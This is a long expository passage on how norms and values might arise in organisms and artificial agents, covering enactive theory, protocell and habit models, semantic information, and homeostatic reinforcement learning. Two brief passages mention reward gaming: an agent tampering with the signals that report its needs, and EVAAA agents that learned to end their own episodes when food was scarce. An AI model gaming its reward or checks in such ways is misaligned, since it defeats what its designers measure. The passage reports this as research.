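Barandiaran and Egbert answer with an idea from Kant, that a thing's norms follow from what makes its existence possible, not from how it happens to be. They use the rule against lying as an example. If everybody lied all the time, communication would be impossible, so truthfulness is a condition of having a language. Similarly, an organism's norms are the conditions for its existence, which it has to keep meeting by its own activity.

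However, this argument supports only a conditional norm. People must mostly tell the truth if they are to communicate, but a liar can accept that and still ask why it gives them a reason to be honest. Similarly, Hume could agree that a bacterium must find sugar to survive, but he would ask why it ought to survive.

Corti makes a related criticism of Mossio, Moreno and their colleagues, whose argument relies on the claim that the system would cease to exist if it behaved otherwise. Rain would not exist if the sun did not warm the water, but it doesn't follow that the sun ought to warm the water. The sun even acts as a constraint here, because it makes the process happen without being changed by it.

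The obvious reply is that the parts of a cell produce one another, while rain does nothing to produce the sun. Corti accepts that this difference in causal structure is real but denies that it creates a norm. If A is needed for B and B is needed for A, we have two causal facts instead of one. The philosopher Justin Garson illustrates the problem with panic disorder. A panic attack can have a closed, self-sustaining organisation, but it would be strange to say that its parts ought to keep it going.

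Defenders could add that a living thing's existence is good in itself, as some philosophers believe. That would supply the missing premise, but the value would then be assumed rather than derived. They could also argue that closure explains why a part is there, and so determines what it should do. Some defenders of the evolutionary account say the same about selection. Corti rejects both versions because a causal explanation doesn't establish what ought to happen. Millikan's evolutionary approach therefore doesn't avoid Hume's problem.

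Corti suggests that a stipulation might work better. For instance, biologists could adopt the convention that a part ought to do whatever helps maintain the organism. The facts would then determine which parts meet the standard, but we would have chosen the standard itself.

This is less than Weber and Varela hoped for, but it preserves an important difference between organisms and coffee machines. Whether a bacterium is about to fall apart doesn't depend on what anybody wants, and neither does what would prevent it. Corti doesn't dispute those facts, only that they amount to an "ought".

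### Is there more to value than staying alive?

Even if survival does ground norms, it may ground too few of them. Barrett points out in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that when enactive theorists define norms precisely, the norms only forbid states that threaten the system's viability. They don't distinguish among the many states in which the system is safe. Yet the same theorists want to explain growth, play and creativity, which seem to involve aiming at something good. Weber and Varela deny that they mean survival for its own sake, and quote Jonas's remark that the real question is "duration of what?"

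Barrett thinks the theory faces a dilemma. If its norms only forbid, an organism aims only to restore itself after a disturbance, not to become better, and any improvement is luck. If the theory adds positive goals, it has to explain how they could come from the organism's autonomy, which so far accounts only for the goal of continuing to exist.

One response is that a single organism may contain several self-maintaining individuals, each with its own norms. One example might be a habit that lasts only because the animal keeps exercising it. Barrett grants that this makes the theory richer, but each of these individuals would still value only its own persistence.

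Norms of this sort would not guide an artificial agent when it was safe. A robot with a low battery would have a reason to recharge, but a fully charged robot in no danger would have no reason to prefer collecting cans to standing still. A designer could also easily imitate these norms with a reward of −1 for dying, which ranks outcomes in the same way. The two would differ in why the standard applied to the agent, and the agent's behaviour might not reveal that difference.

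### Can software have closure?

Rubin and colleagues argue that current language models lack closure, even though they now contain many loops. A model can adapt to what it reads in a conversation, use tools and respond to the results, store memories, and acquire stable tendencies from human feedback. But these loops circulate information and do not produce the computers, power supplies and training procedures they depend on, and people still set the objectives.

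They also make the more ambitious claim that closure is not algorithmic. They distinguish three things this might mean:

- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour.
- No finite set of axioms can capture the system completely.
- A computer model may predict the system correctly and still fail to explain it.

They associate the first two claims with Robert Rosen and the third with Maturana, Varela and later enactive theorists. Only the first claim would rule out an accurate simulation in principle.

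Rosen held that no computer could fully simulate an organism that produces all of its own efficient causes, the things that do the producing. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues replied with a computable model of Rosen's scheme. Rubin and colleagues object that the model's equations misrepresent the scheme, and that it counts as computable only if a computation may run forever. If every computation must finish, they argue, somebody has to check that all the causal loops will close in a finite time. This check would run into the halting problem, since no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

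The argument from halting is weak. The theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program halts, but we can still prove that some programs halt and that others don't. Much software, such as operating systems, is also meant to run indefinitely. Rubin and colleagues describe living systems as processes that do not halt, so it is odd to require a model of one to halt. They acknowledge that computer scientists widely accept the notion of computability in the 2009 model, and they call their own conclusions provisional.

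Still, a computer could simulate closure without having it. In a simulated cell, the metabolism rebuilds the membrane and the membrane contains the metabolism, but the chip running the simulation is unaffected if the cell dies. Nave found the same difference between the control centre and the bacterium, and it is a better reason for doubt than the halting problem.

The case for software begins with the definition, which concerns relations among constraints and does not mention chemistry. Hamidi and Deacon think the pattern behind autogenesis could occur in other materials, but they insist on a physical agent that must work against the tendency of ordered things to run down. Moreno and Mossio require a system to produce only part of the conditions for its own existence. A cell doesn't make the sugar it eats or the water around it, so perhaps the processor could likewise count as part of a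 program's surroundings.

A program could be stored in memory that loses its contents within seconds unless the program's parts keep rewriting one another. If they stopped, the program would be lost, and restoring the power would not bring it back. Its structure would depend on its activity, as a bacterium's does. A sceptic could object that the processor carries out every step of the rewriting, while nothing outside a cell carries out the cell's reactions for it. Rubin and colleagues add that claims to have built a closed system often come into question again when the system is described at a different level. The program might look closed at the level of its code but not at the level of the machine.

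This difficulty doesn't arise for today's language models, because their weights, the numbers learned in training, remain on a disk whether or not the model does anything.

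## Artificial-life models of how norms arise

Artificial life is the study of living processes through simulations, robots and simple chemical systems. Researchers in this field have tried to build working models of the organisational view, in which a system's own dynamics determine what counts as doing well or badly. They can use such a model to trace exactly where a standard comes from in one system and how much of it the modeller put there, though no model can prove that a bacterium ought to survive.

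### Ashby's essential variables

Much of this work goes back to *Design for a Brain* (1952), by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby built on the physiologist Walter Cannon's work on homeostasis. He described the body's internal conditions using essential variables, quantities such as energy or temperature that must stay within limits for the animal to survive. If each variable has its own axis, the animal's condition is a point, and the conditions it can survive form a region. With food and water as the axes, the point for a foraging animal moves towards the edge where it would die of thirst, and drinking moves it back. Behaviour is adaptive as long as it keeps the point inside the region.

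Ethologists have used this picture to model eating and drinking, and engineers have used it to design robot controllers. Barandiaran and Egbert find two problems with the boundary, which is usually all-or-nothing. An animal just inside it counts as doing as well as one in the middle, and an animal that crosses it is dead, so the model can't represent a failure from which the animal recovers. Di Paolo proposed adaptivity to solve a similar problem in the theory of autopoiesis, but his definition applies only when the animal is "sufficiently close" to the boundary, and he doesn't say how close that is.

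The other problem is that models separate setting a norm from following it. In some, the researcher sets the viability boundary by hand and then studies how an agent stays inside it. In others, the boundary comes from a simulated metabolism, but the system has no behaviour. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer called the separation "somewhat artificial" but thought it reasonable for anyone willing to take the animal's existence for granted. Barandiaran and Egbert had linked metabolism and behaviour in earlier models, but the boundary in those models was the point at which the cell burst or ran out of catalyst. They think a real cell loses viability sooner, when decay begins to outpace repair.

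### A cell that sets its own boundary

Their protocell has only two ingredients. The autocatalysts, A, stand for all the molecules of a metabolism taken together, and F stands for its food. Two units of A can turn one unit of F into a third unit of A, and this reaction can also run backwards. Meanwhile A breaks down into waste:

$$2A + F \rightleftharpoons 3A, \qquad A \rightarrow \text{waste}$$

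With square brackets for concentrations, the amount of A changes at the rate

$$\frac{d[A]}{dt} = -\frac{k_b[A]^3}{6} + \frac{k_f[F][A]^2}{2} - k_d[A]$$

where $k_b = 0.45$ and $k_f = k_d = 1$. The terms describe the backward reaction, the production of new A, and decay. Production depends on the square of [A]. If [A] halves, production falls to a quarter while decay only halves, so a cell with too little A can't keep up. When [A] is high, the backward reaction, which depends on the cube, stops it from growing for ever.

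If food stays at [F] = 1.4, [A] has three resting points: 0, about 1.76 and about 7.57. The middle one is unstable, so a cell that starts above it grows until [A] reaches 7.57, and a cell that starts below it shrinks until it dies. When [F] is below about 1.09, the only resting point is 0, so the cell dies however much A it starts with.

A cell with [A] = 1.5 at this food level produces A at a rate of about 1.58 but loses it at about 1.75, so it is dying. It would still recover if [F] promptly rose above about 1.56, the level at which production balances losses when [A] = 1.5. If the food arrives only after [A] has fallen to 1, [F] has to exceed 2.15.

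Barandiaran and Egbert use these dynamics to divide the states of a living cell into regions:

| Region | What happens there | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Viable | The cell stays alive if its surroundings do not change | Metabolism and food level |
| Precarious | The cell will die unless its surroundings change | Metabolism and food level |
| Terminal | The cell is still alive but will die whatever happens to its surroundings | Metabolism and limits on how fast its food supply can rise |
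| Adaptive | The cell is in the precarious region, but its behaviour can bring it back | Also its behaviour and the layout of the environment |
| Futile | The cell is in the precarious region, and nothing it can do will bring it back | Also its behaviour and the layout of the environment |

They then define a normative field, which assigns to every point in the precarious region the smallest steady increase in food that would return the cell to the viable region in time. The field is zero in the viable region, small for a cell that has plenty of A but little food, and large for a cell that is short of both. Precariousness is therefore a matter of degree, and the cell can recover from it.

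The modellers chose the reactions and constants but not the value 1.76, which follows from the chemistry and changes with the food level. The terminal region depends more on their choices. In the equation alone, enough food would rescue any cell with some A left, so Barandiaran and Egbert assume a limit on how quickly [F] can rise. A real protocell's membrane might impose such a limit by letting food through slowly, but this model has no membrane.

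The norm depends on what would happen to the cell under different conditions, and nothing in the cell's present state specifies it. It isn't a part of the cell or a force acting on it. Barandiaran and Egbert conclude that it makes no sense to say that norms cause or regulate anything.

### Three cells looking for food

To study how a cell might follow its norm, Barandiaran and Egbert put the metabolism in a body that could move across a flat surface, where food was concentrated around one peak. The cell swam like the bacterium *E. coli*, running straight while the food level seemed to be rising and otherwise tumbling into a new random direction. Its estimate of the change in food included random errors, so it sometimes went the wrong way.

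Three typical cells started at different distances from the peak of the food concentration. One first moved slightly away from the food, then turned and moved up the gradient, but too late to survive. Another started in the precarious region, where it would have died if it had stayed put. It headed for the food, wandered off, and turned back into the viable region. It then left that region once more before returning for good. The third survived in the viable region.

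Barandiaran and Egbert call behaviour norm-following if its effect on the cell's situation correlates positively with the normative field. By this definition, the cell that died was following its norm at the end, because it was going the right way, though too slowly to survive. The cell that survived made two mistakes that wouldn't count as mistakes in a model with a single fatal boundary.

In a simplified version, the cell makes no errors and heads straight for the peak, where [F] is 2, at a speed equal to a tenth of its distance from the peak. Suppose again that a cell starts with [A] = 1.5 where [F] is 1.4. After two units of time it has reached a food level of 1.57, which would have been enough to save it at the start. But [A] has fallen to about 1.1, and the cell now needs a food level of about 1.98. It dies on its way to the food. A cell that starts in the same place with [A] = 1.6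 survives. The cell that started with 1.5 was in the futile region from the beginning, though a faster cell might not have been.

### Following a norm blindly

The cell's metabolism sets the norm but does not influence where the cell swims. The swimming mechanism responds only to [F] and would work the same way whatever happened to [A]. It benefits the cell only because more food is always good in this model. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge this limit, and doubt that a system that follows its norm so blindly is an agent in the full sense.

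Suppose a poison at the peak made A break down three and a half times as fast. The cell would still swim to the peak, even though it would need a food level of about 2.05 to stay alive there and the level is only 2.

As a remedy, they propose making behaviour depend on [A], so that the state of the metabolism affects where the cell goes. They had already modelled this with Di Paolo in 2010, calling it metabolism-based chemotaxis. Such a cell can respond to a poison or an unfamiliar food without a special sensor for it, because anything that affects its metabolism can also affect its movement. Experiments have found metabolism-dependent steering in many species of bacteria, though biologists once assumed that bacteria steer independently of their metabolism.

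Metabolism can also be a misleading guide to direction. In the cell that starts with [A] = 1.5, [A] falls faster and faster even as the cell swims towards food. If the cell ran when [A] rose and tumbled when it fell, it would keep abandoning the right direction. Barandiaran and Egbert mention that behaviour could respond to a combination of [A] and [F], which would let a cell use both the quick external signal and the slower one that reflects its own condition.

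Even if a cell steered by its metabolism, the norm would belong to it only if the cell were an individual, and a single reaction that speeds itself up isn't enough to make it one. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge this, and say their model deals with only one of the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped set out in 2009. The same equation could describe chemicals in a beaker. It has two stable states, and nothing in the mathematics makes zero the bad one.

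*A Matter of Time* (2026) makes a related criticism of the whole approach, from Ashby to the 2009 definition. It credits the approach with drawing attention to viability and to how systems compensate for disturbances. But if something counts as an agent whenever an observer can pick out a state it seems to prefer, the word "agent" excludes very little. The protocell partly escapes this criticism because its boundary doesn't depend on an observer, though an observer still decides that staying above the boundary counts as success, unless the organisational argument can justify it.

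Researchers can use cellular automata to study individuals that nobody explicitly built into the model. These automata are grids in which each cell changes according to the state of its neighbours. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, a pattern of five live cells called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. The rules apply only to single cells, and the live cells that make up the glider keep changing, but the pattern persists. Because this world is so simple, researchers can work out exactly which processes produce the pattern and which disturbances it can survive. *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean automata* (Gaul, 2024) extends this analysis to a larger family of automata, and then to worlds in which space is continuous. These patterns are better candidates for individuals than the protocell is. But a glider does nothing to avoid the disturbances that would destroy it, so it can't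 follow a norm even in the protocell's limited way.

### Habits that keep themselves going

Building a robot with a metabolism is much harder than simulating one. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) describes an alternative, first proposed by Di Paolo, that replaces the metabolism with a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour, such as having coffee every morning.

Egbert and Barandiaran built a model of this in 2014. Its controller records what a simulated robot did in each situation, which includes both what the robot senses and what its motors are doing. Each record fades with time but becomes stronger whenever the robot returns to a similar situation, and the robot tends to repeat what it did there before. A pattern of behaviour that keeps leading the robot back to the same situations therefore maintains the records that produce it, while other patterns disappear. The process resembles the protocell's,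 with repetition in place of production and the fading of records in place of decay.

On this approach, an event is good or bad for a habit depending on whether it helps the habit continue. Nobody has to specify in advance which habits the robot will form, so the robot could acquire new norms as it learned, which is an advantage over a list of essential variables. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that the organisation of behaviour could ground an artificial agent's values and goals much as biological autonomy does for living things.

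What helps a habit survive may not help the agent survive. Smoking is one of the examples in *The Problem of Meaning*, and whatever keeps that habit going is good for the habit but bad for the smoker's lungs. A person's body gives us some basis for calling the habit harmful. A robot without a metabolism has only its habits, so the theory needs a further standard for deciding which should take priority when two of them conflict. One candidate is the stability of the whole network of habits, but a network can be stable because one compulsion has crowded out everything else.

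### Adding physics

A habit in a computer fades because a programmer wrote a rule for forgetting, whereas a cell decays because of the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of ordered things to run down. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) treats this difference as decisive. Following Di Paolo and the theorist Mark Bickhard, it bases norms on thermodynamic precariousness and holds that information processing without it carries "no existential stake". It also adopts a test of basic autonomy that Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues proposed in 2004. To pass, a system must keep itself far from equilibrium with an active boundary, a means of converting energy, and internal processes that continually regenerate the network producing them. Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell lacks the first two.

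Thermina, a model that Miguel Aguilera and Barandiaran published in 2024, uses stochastic thermodynamics, which tracks energy and entropy in small systems subject to random fluctuations. In this model, continued entropy production is the sign that the agent is maintaining itself, because staying ordered requires a continual flow of energy. Using energy isn't enough, since a campfire does that too. The energy has to go into building and repairing an organised structure rather than simply dissipate.

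Hamidi and Deacon object that Thermina assumes the answer to this question. An externally supplied "charger" provides its energy, and the model's arrangement ensures that dissipation does useful work. They contrast it with Deacon's hypothetical autogen, which has to produce the constraint that makes its use of energy productive.

The charger alone doesn't seem a serious fault, since cells also get their energy from outside. The complaint about the arrangement is stronger, because if the structure that makes energy useful stays in place whether or not the agent keeps working, the agent has less to lose than a cell does. By that standard, though, the autogen's advantage is still mostly theoretical.

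### Measuring what knowledge does for survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure the part of a system's information about its environment that affects whether it survives. They use "syntactic information" for any correlation between the system and its environment, and "semantic information" for the part of that correlation the system needs to continue existing. They reject definitions that rely on a goal assigned by an outsider, since such information has meaning for the outsider. They also avoid appealing to natural selection, because they want a measure that works for protocells and artificial organisms with no evolutionary past.

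Their method compares what happens to the system with what would have happened if someone had scrambled the correlation. It needs a viability function, $V$, to measure how far the system still exists. They use the negative of Shannon entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over the system's possible states $x$:

$$V = \sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

The value of the information is then the difference that scrambling makes to viability after a chosen time $\tau$:

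$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}}(\tau) - V_{\text{scrambled}}(\tau)$$

If you swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to turn to dust within a year, so the value is close to zero. It is also close to zero for hurricanes over an hour, provided each one is moved to another stretch of warm sea beneath cool air. A hurricane needs a flow of energy to exist, but it doesn't need information about its particular surroundings. A bird that has hidden food for the winter does need such information, because if you move it to a random part of the forest, its memories no longer match the hiding places and it is more likely to starve. The value can also be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

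To measure semantic information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the most thorough scrambling that leaves viability unchanged. Suppose that a bird remembers which of eight trees holds its food, which is 3 bits of information, but has time to search four trees before it starves. It would survive just as well if it knew only which half of the trees to search. Only 1 of the 3 bits is then semantic, so the bird scores one third on their measure of semantic efficiency. A second version of the measure covers information that a system acquires over time, as a bacterium does when it follows a gradient.

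The measure is objective once someone has chosen several things: where the system ends and its environment begins, how long to wait, which initial conditions to consider, how to scramble the information, and what counts as existing. For humans, they suggest timescales from a tenth of a second to a century. They also discuss choosing the boundary, timescale and initial conditions to maximize semantic information, which might allow a computer to find agents in raw physical data.

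Kolchinsky and Wolpert's choice of entropy is harder to defend in general. A system with high entropy is unlikely to be in any small set of states, including the few in which it is alive, but low entropy doesn't mean that it is alive. In a population of protocells at a constant food level, described only by [A], the survivors all eventually settle at one value and the dead all settle at zero. A fully dead population then has the same entropy as a fully living one, and a half-dead population has higher entropy than either. A description that included the position of every molecule could avoid this result, since the remains of a dead cell can be scattered in far more ways than a living cell can be arranged. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow for other viability functions, but then the researcher is again deciding what it means for the system to survive.

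For machines, it matters a great deal how the researcher defines continued existence. If a can-collecting robot forgets where its charger is, its battery goes flat but its parts stay in order. Knowing the way to the charger is therefore worth almost nothing if the researcher measures its value by the entropy of those parts over the following week, but it is vital if the researcher counts the robot as existing only while it has charge.

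## Bodily needs written in as reward

A robot without a metabolism can still have a battery that runs down, motors that overheat and joints that wear out. Homeostatic reinforcement learning bases reward on internal variables such as battery charge and motor temperature. The designer chooses the variables and a preferred value, or set point, for each, and the agent receives reward for moving closer to those values. The same meal is therefore worth more to a hungry agent than to a full one. This approach falls between the two traditions because the reward depends on the agent's own condition, but the designer decides which conditions are good.

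In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a drive such as hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived the idea to fill gaps in two other theories. Models of homeostasis could explain why an animal eats when its energy is low, but not how it learns where to find food. Reinforcement learning could explain the learning, but took the reward as given.

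### Reward as the relief of a need

Like Ashby, Keramati and Gutkin represent an animal's internal condition as a point $H_t$, with one coordinate $h_{i,t}$ for each variable, such as glucose or temperature. The drive $D$ measures how far this point is from the set point $H^*$:

$$D(H_t)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ control how steeply the drive rises as the animal's condition gets worse. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

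$$r = D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose that hunger is the only need and that the drive is the square of the deficit, which is what the formula gives when $n=4$ and $m=2$. A meal that reduces the deficit by 0.4 earns a reward of $0.81-0.25=0.56$ if the deficit starts at 0.9, but only $0.25-0.01=0.24$ if it starts at 0.5. If the deficit starts at 0.5, a meal of size 1 takes the agent 0.5 past the set point, so the drive is unchanged and the reward is zero. A larger meal earns a negative reward.

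The squared drive also makes the agent averse to risk. At a deficit of 0.5, a guaranteed meal of 0.2 gives a reward of 0.16, while a coin toss between a meal of 0.4 and no meal gives 0.12 on average. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could move between two compartments with the same average payoff, and it came to prefer the one where the payoff varied less. This risk aversion is weaker than the cap on the probability of harm that Hamidi and Deacon described, since the agent could still take the risk for a large enough meal.

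A strong need makes satisfying a different one less rewarding. If the agent in the example also has a water deficit of 0.9, the value of the meal falls from 0.24 to about 0.04. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals. This effect occurs only if $m$ is greater than 1, because otherwise the drives add up and thirst doesn't change the value of food.

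### Why seeking relief keeps the agent near its set point

An agent that gets rewards for relieving hunger might seem to have a reason to starve itself first. Adding up its rewards shows why this doesn't pay. With $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, the discounted total is

$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\gamma^2(D_2-D_3)+\cdots$$

Each drive after the first appears twice. $D_1$, for example, appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and a weight of $\gamma$, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. Collecting the terms in this way gives

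$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D_0-(1-\gamma)\big(D_1+\gamma D_2+\gamma^2D_3+\cdots\big)$$

The agent can't change the starting drive $D_0$, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping later drives low. Seeking reward therefore amounts to staying near the set point. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that eventually reach the set point, but it also holds for an agent that carries on indefinitely, as long as its drive stays bounded.

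Because a drive is never negative, the total can never exceed $D_0$. An agent that starts at its set point can't do better than zero, which it gets by staying there. If it lets its drive rise to 0.25 and then eats until it is back at the set point, with $\gamma$ at 0.9, it loses 0.25 and gains only 0.225. If the reward for eating were proportional to hunger and there were no penalty for getting hungry, the agent could gain by letting itself get hungry before eating.

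The protection against leaving a deficit unmet depends on discounting. If $\gamma$ is 1, the intermediate drives cancel, and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final one. Consider an agent with a deficit of 0.9 that immediately eats two meals of 0.4, one after the other, and then keeps its deficit at 0.1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, it earns 0.76, whereas an agent that waits ten steps before doing the same earns about 0.27. Without discounting, both earn 0.80, and so would an agent that let its deficit double before eating enough to bring it down to 0.1.

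Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy, and suggest that this is why they do. But the conclusion depends on rewarding changes in the drive. An agent penalized at every step by the size of its drive would have a reason to eat promptly even without discounting. The argument therefore explains discounting in animals only if their rewards come from reductions in the drive.

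In an agent that never dies and discounts future rewards, penalising a drive and rewarding its reduction favour the same behaviour, but one may be easier to learn from. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and found that the change in drive worked best. Singh and colleagues saw a similar effect in their hungry-thirsty agents.

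Death also has a different value under the two rewards if the simulation stops when an agent dies. If the agent is penalized at every step, the penalties end when it dies, so dying is worth as much as spending forever at the set point. If the agent is rewarded for relief, dying is worth as much as staying forever in the condition in which it died. This is much better, but it still doesn't make death worse than staying near death forever. A designer who wants it to be worse has to add a penalty for dying.

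### Acting before the need arises

Critics of Hull pointed out that animals often act before a need arises, eating before they run short of energy and shivering at a signal that predicts cold. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal.

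Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with simulated agents that could respond to the cue by warming up or doing nothing. Warming up increases the drive at first but prevents a larger increase an hour later, so the agents learned to do it. Hull's theory had no way to weigh an immediate disadvantage against a later benefit, whereas reinforcement learning does this routinely.

A harder problem is how an animal could learn to avoid fatal conditions without experiencing them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point, knew nothing, and moved one unit up or down at each step. Over a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. A random walker often returns to states it has already visited, and by the time the agent did so, it had learned that moving away from the set point was bad. Among 100,000 such agents over 1,500 steps, the largest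 deviation was 61 units. Whether this is safe depends on where the fatal limit lies, and the model has no such limit. Unlike an animal, its agents also don't lose energy while they learn.

Another difficulty for Hull was that food injected into a vein reduces hunger but often isn't rewarding. In an experiment on thirst, animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain calculates the reward from the taste and feel of food or water, which predict its effect on the body. This lets the animal learn before it has digested its meal, but the prediction can be wrong. Saccharin, for instance, tastes as if it contained energy, and animals seek it out.

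One way to model very tasty food is to add a fixed bonus to the agent's reward for eating it. With a squared drive, this has the same effect as raising the set point. A bonus of 0.08 on each meal of size 0.4 leads the agent to keep its energy 0.1 above the level that the designer chose. The bonus also removes the upper limit on total reward, because the agent can collect it repeatedly. The proof that seeking reward keeps an agent healthy therefore requires an accurate estimate of what each outcome does to the body. An agent could also make that estimate inaccurate by tampering with the signals that report its needs.

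The editors of eLife rejected Keramati and Gutkin's first submission of this work. In the published reviews, one editor objected that people and many animals violate homeostasis, for example by taking drugs. The model of overeating partly answers this objection, but by adding a reward unrelated to need. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated variable, which leaves out novelty and company. They also note that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young.

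### Learning to move in order to eat

The early simulations had few states and simple actions. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews later work that combines the same reward with deep neural networks. In a 2024 study by Yoshida, Daikoku, Nagai and Kuniyoshi, agents learned to control a simulated body through continuous motor commands, in some cases using images as well as other senses. They received no reward for moving but learned to coordinate the whole body because they had to move to get food.

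In their earlier paper, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues describe this as outsourcing the complexity of the reward to the interaction between the body and its environment. The designer writes a short formula, and the details of good behaviour depend on where the food is and how the legs work. This makes the approach attractive for open-ended environments. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* describes agents with a homeostatic reward that learned to forage, fight and build shelters in Crafter, a simulated survival world. But the designer still makes many choices indirectly, since an agent learns to build shelters only in a world where shelters help it survive.

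An agent that senses its internal state can also tell how well it has been doing. Yoshida (2025) trained a homeostatic agent, using a network with memory, to choose among three food sources whose payoffs changed over time. Because the reward depended on its internal state, the agent could infer from its own sensations how rewarding its last choice had been, and it learned to explore when conditions changed.

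The 2025 review also covers a physical robot that learned from a homeostatic reward, and models of salt appetite, cocaine addiction and the loss of pleasure in depression. One group gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action, which helped the agent explore and adapt in a changing world. Some researchers extend the idea of a set point to money, on the theory that people set themselves financial targets. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies the idea to agents that share one another's needs. These extensions make the framework more flexible but less constrained, because researchers can't take a person's financial set point from physiology.

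### A survival test for learning agents

*EVAAA* (Sungwoo Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a three-dimensional world for testing how much an agent can learn from such a reward. The agent has four essential variables: satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue damage. They change over time and with the agent's actions, and the episode ends if any of them leaves its viable range. The agent can move forward, turn left or right, eat, or do nothing. It senses its four variables directly and also has vision, smell, and sensors for temperature and collisions.

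Training takes place in worlds of increasing difficulty:

| Level | What the agent faces |
|---|---|
| 1 | Food and water in open fields |
| 2 | Obstacles such as bonfires and rocks, and landmarks that show where resources are |
| 3 | Partly walled terrain, with food in a single random region in the harder version |
| 4 | A patrolling predator, and a cycle of day and night |

The reward follows the same rule throughout. Seven further tests put the agents in situations they didn't encounter in training. Some are simple, such as choosing between two resources according to need. Others require the agents to risk injury for a resource, find their way around a Y-shaped maze, or change plans when their internal state suddenly shifts.

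Lee and colleagues compared three learning algorithms: DQN, which learned the Atari games discussed earlier; PPO, which adjusts its policy directly; and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. DQN and PPO could survive only in the easiest version of the first level. DreamerV3 survived longest at every level, but performance fell sharply once the agents had to search for food that appeared in a single random region. All three did better on the complex levels after training on easier ones.

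Eight people took the same seven tests and succeeded almost every time. DreamerV3 was the best of the three algorithms but fell well short of them. Training it on harder levels didn't reliably improve its results, and it sometimes did worse on the basic tests afterward. Nobody had to rewrite the reward for each world, but what the agents learned from it often failed to transfer. The algorithms also started without the general knowledge that the human players had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

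Learning failed completely when the researchers removed the agents' access to their own essential variables or their vision. The first result would be expected from the formula, because an agent that can't sense its hunger can't tell why the same food is sometimes worth a lot and sometimes nothing.

Some agents trained with food in a single random region learned to end the episode themselves when they couldn't find any, because a new episode would begin. The main formula in *EVAAA* rewards reducing deviation from the set points, but an appendix also gives the reward as minus the distance from them, which would mean that dying stops the losses. Under either formula, these agents had learned from a reward based on survival in a world where dying carried little penalty.

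### Making the agent vulnerable

In most of these systems, hunger does not make an agent worse at choosing actions, because the network that chooses them runs the same way whether the agent's drive is 0.81 or 0.01. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making machines vulnerable, so that a poor internal state would impair the abilities they need in order to recover. They drew on soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials that can be damaged and can sense what is happening to them.

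Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, applied the idea to a neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Some digits raise the network's learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example, and others lower it. The network regulates its internal state according to how it classifies each digit, so a mistake can affect its ability to learn from later examples. This vulnerability helped when the correct labels changed over time and the network had to replace what it had learned.

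This brings the network closer to Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell, where being in a bad state also makes that state harder to leave. A drive that only affects the reward doesn't have this effect.

The resemblance is limited, though. Man and colleagues decided which digits would help or harm the network, and could have swapped them. A lower learning rate isn't always harmful, since a network that already classifies everything correctly needs little further learning. And if the learning rate falls to zero, the network can no longer adapt, but it continues to exist with its weights intact, much as the electricity control centre in Nave's comparison stays intact without power.

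### Does an engineer's set point belong to the agent?

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, argue that a variable can be internal to an agent because of its function, wherever it is physically located. Such a variable should have its own dynamics, partly shielded from the outside world, stay relatively stable, and be the source of the agent's primary reward. Software can meet these conditions, so on this view a simulated agent can have needs.

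The best argument for this side is that animals don't choose their set points either. Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the set point, and the constants $m$ and $n$, as parameters tuned by evolution. If a body temperature of 37°C can be a person's own standard even though natural selection produced it, it is hard to see why a robot's standard can't be its own just because an engineer produced it. Oliver Hulme and colleagues have argued that drive functions are compatible with curves showing an animal's probability of survival. An engineer could similarly measure how likely a robot is to break down at each temperature and base the drive on the results, rather than picking a number arbitrarily.

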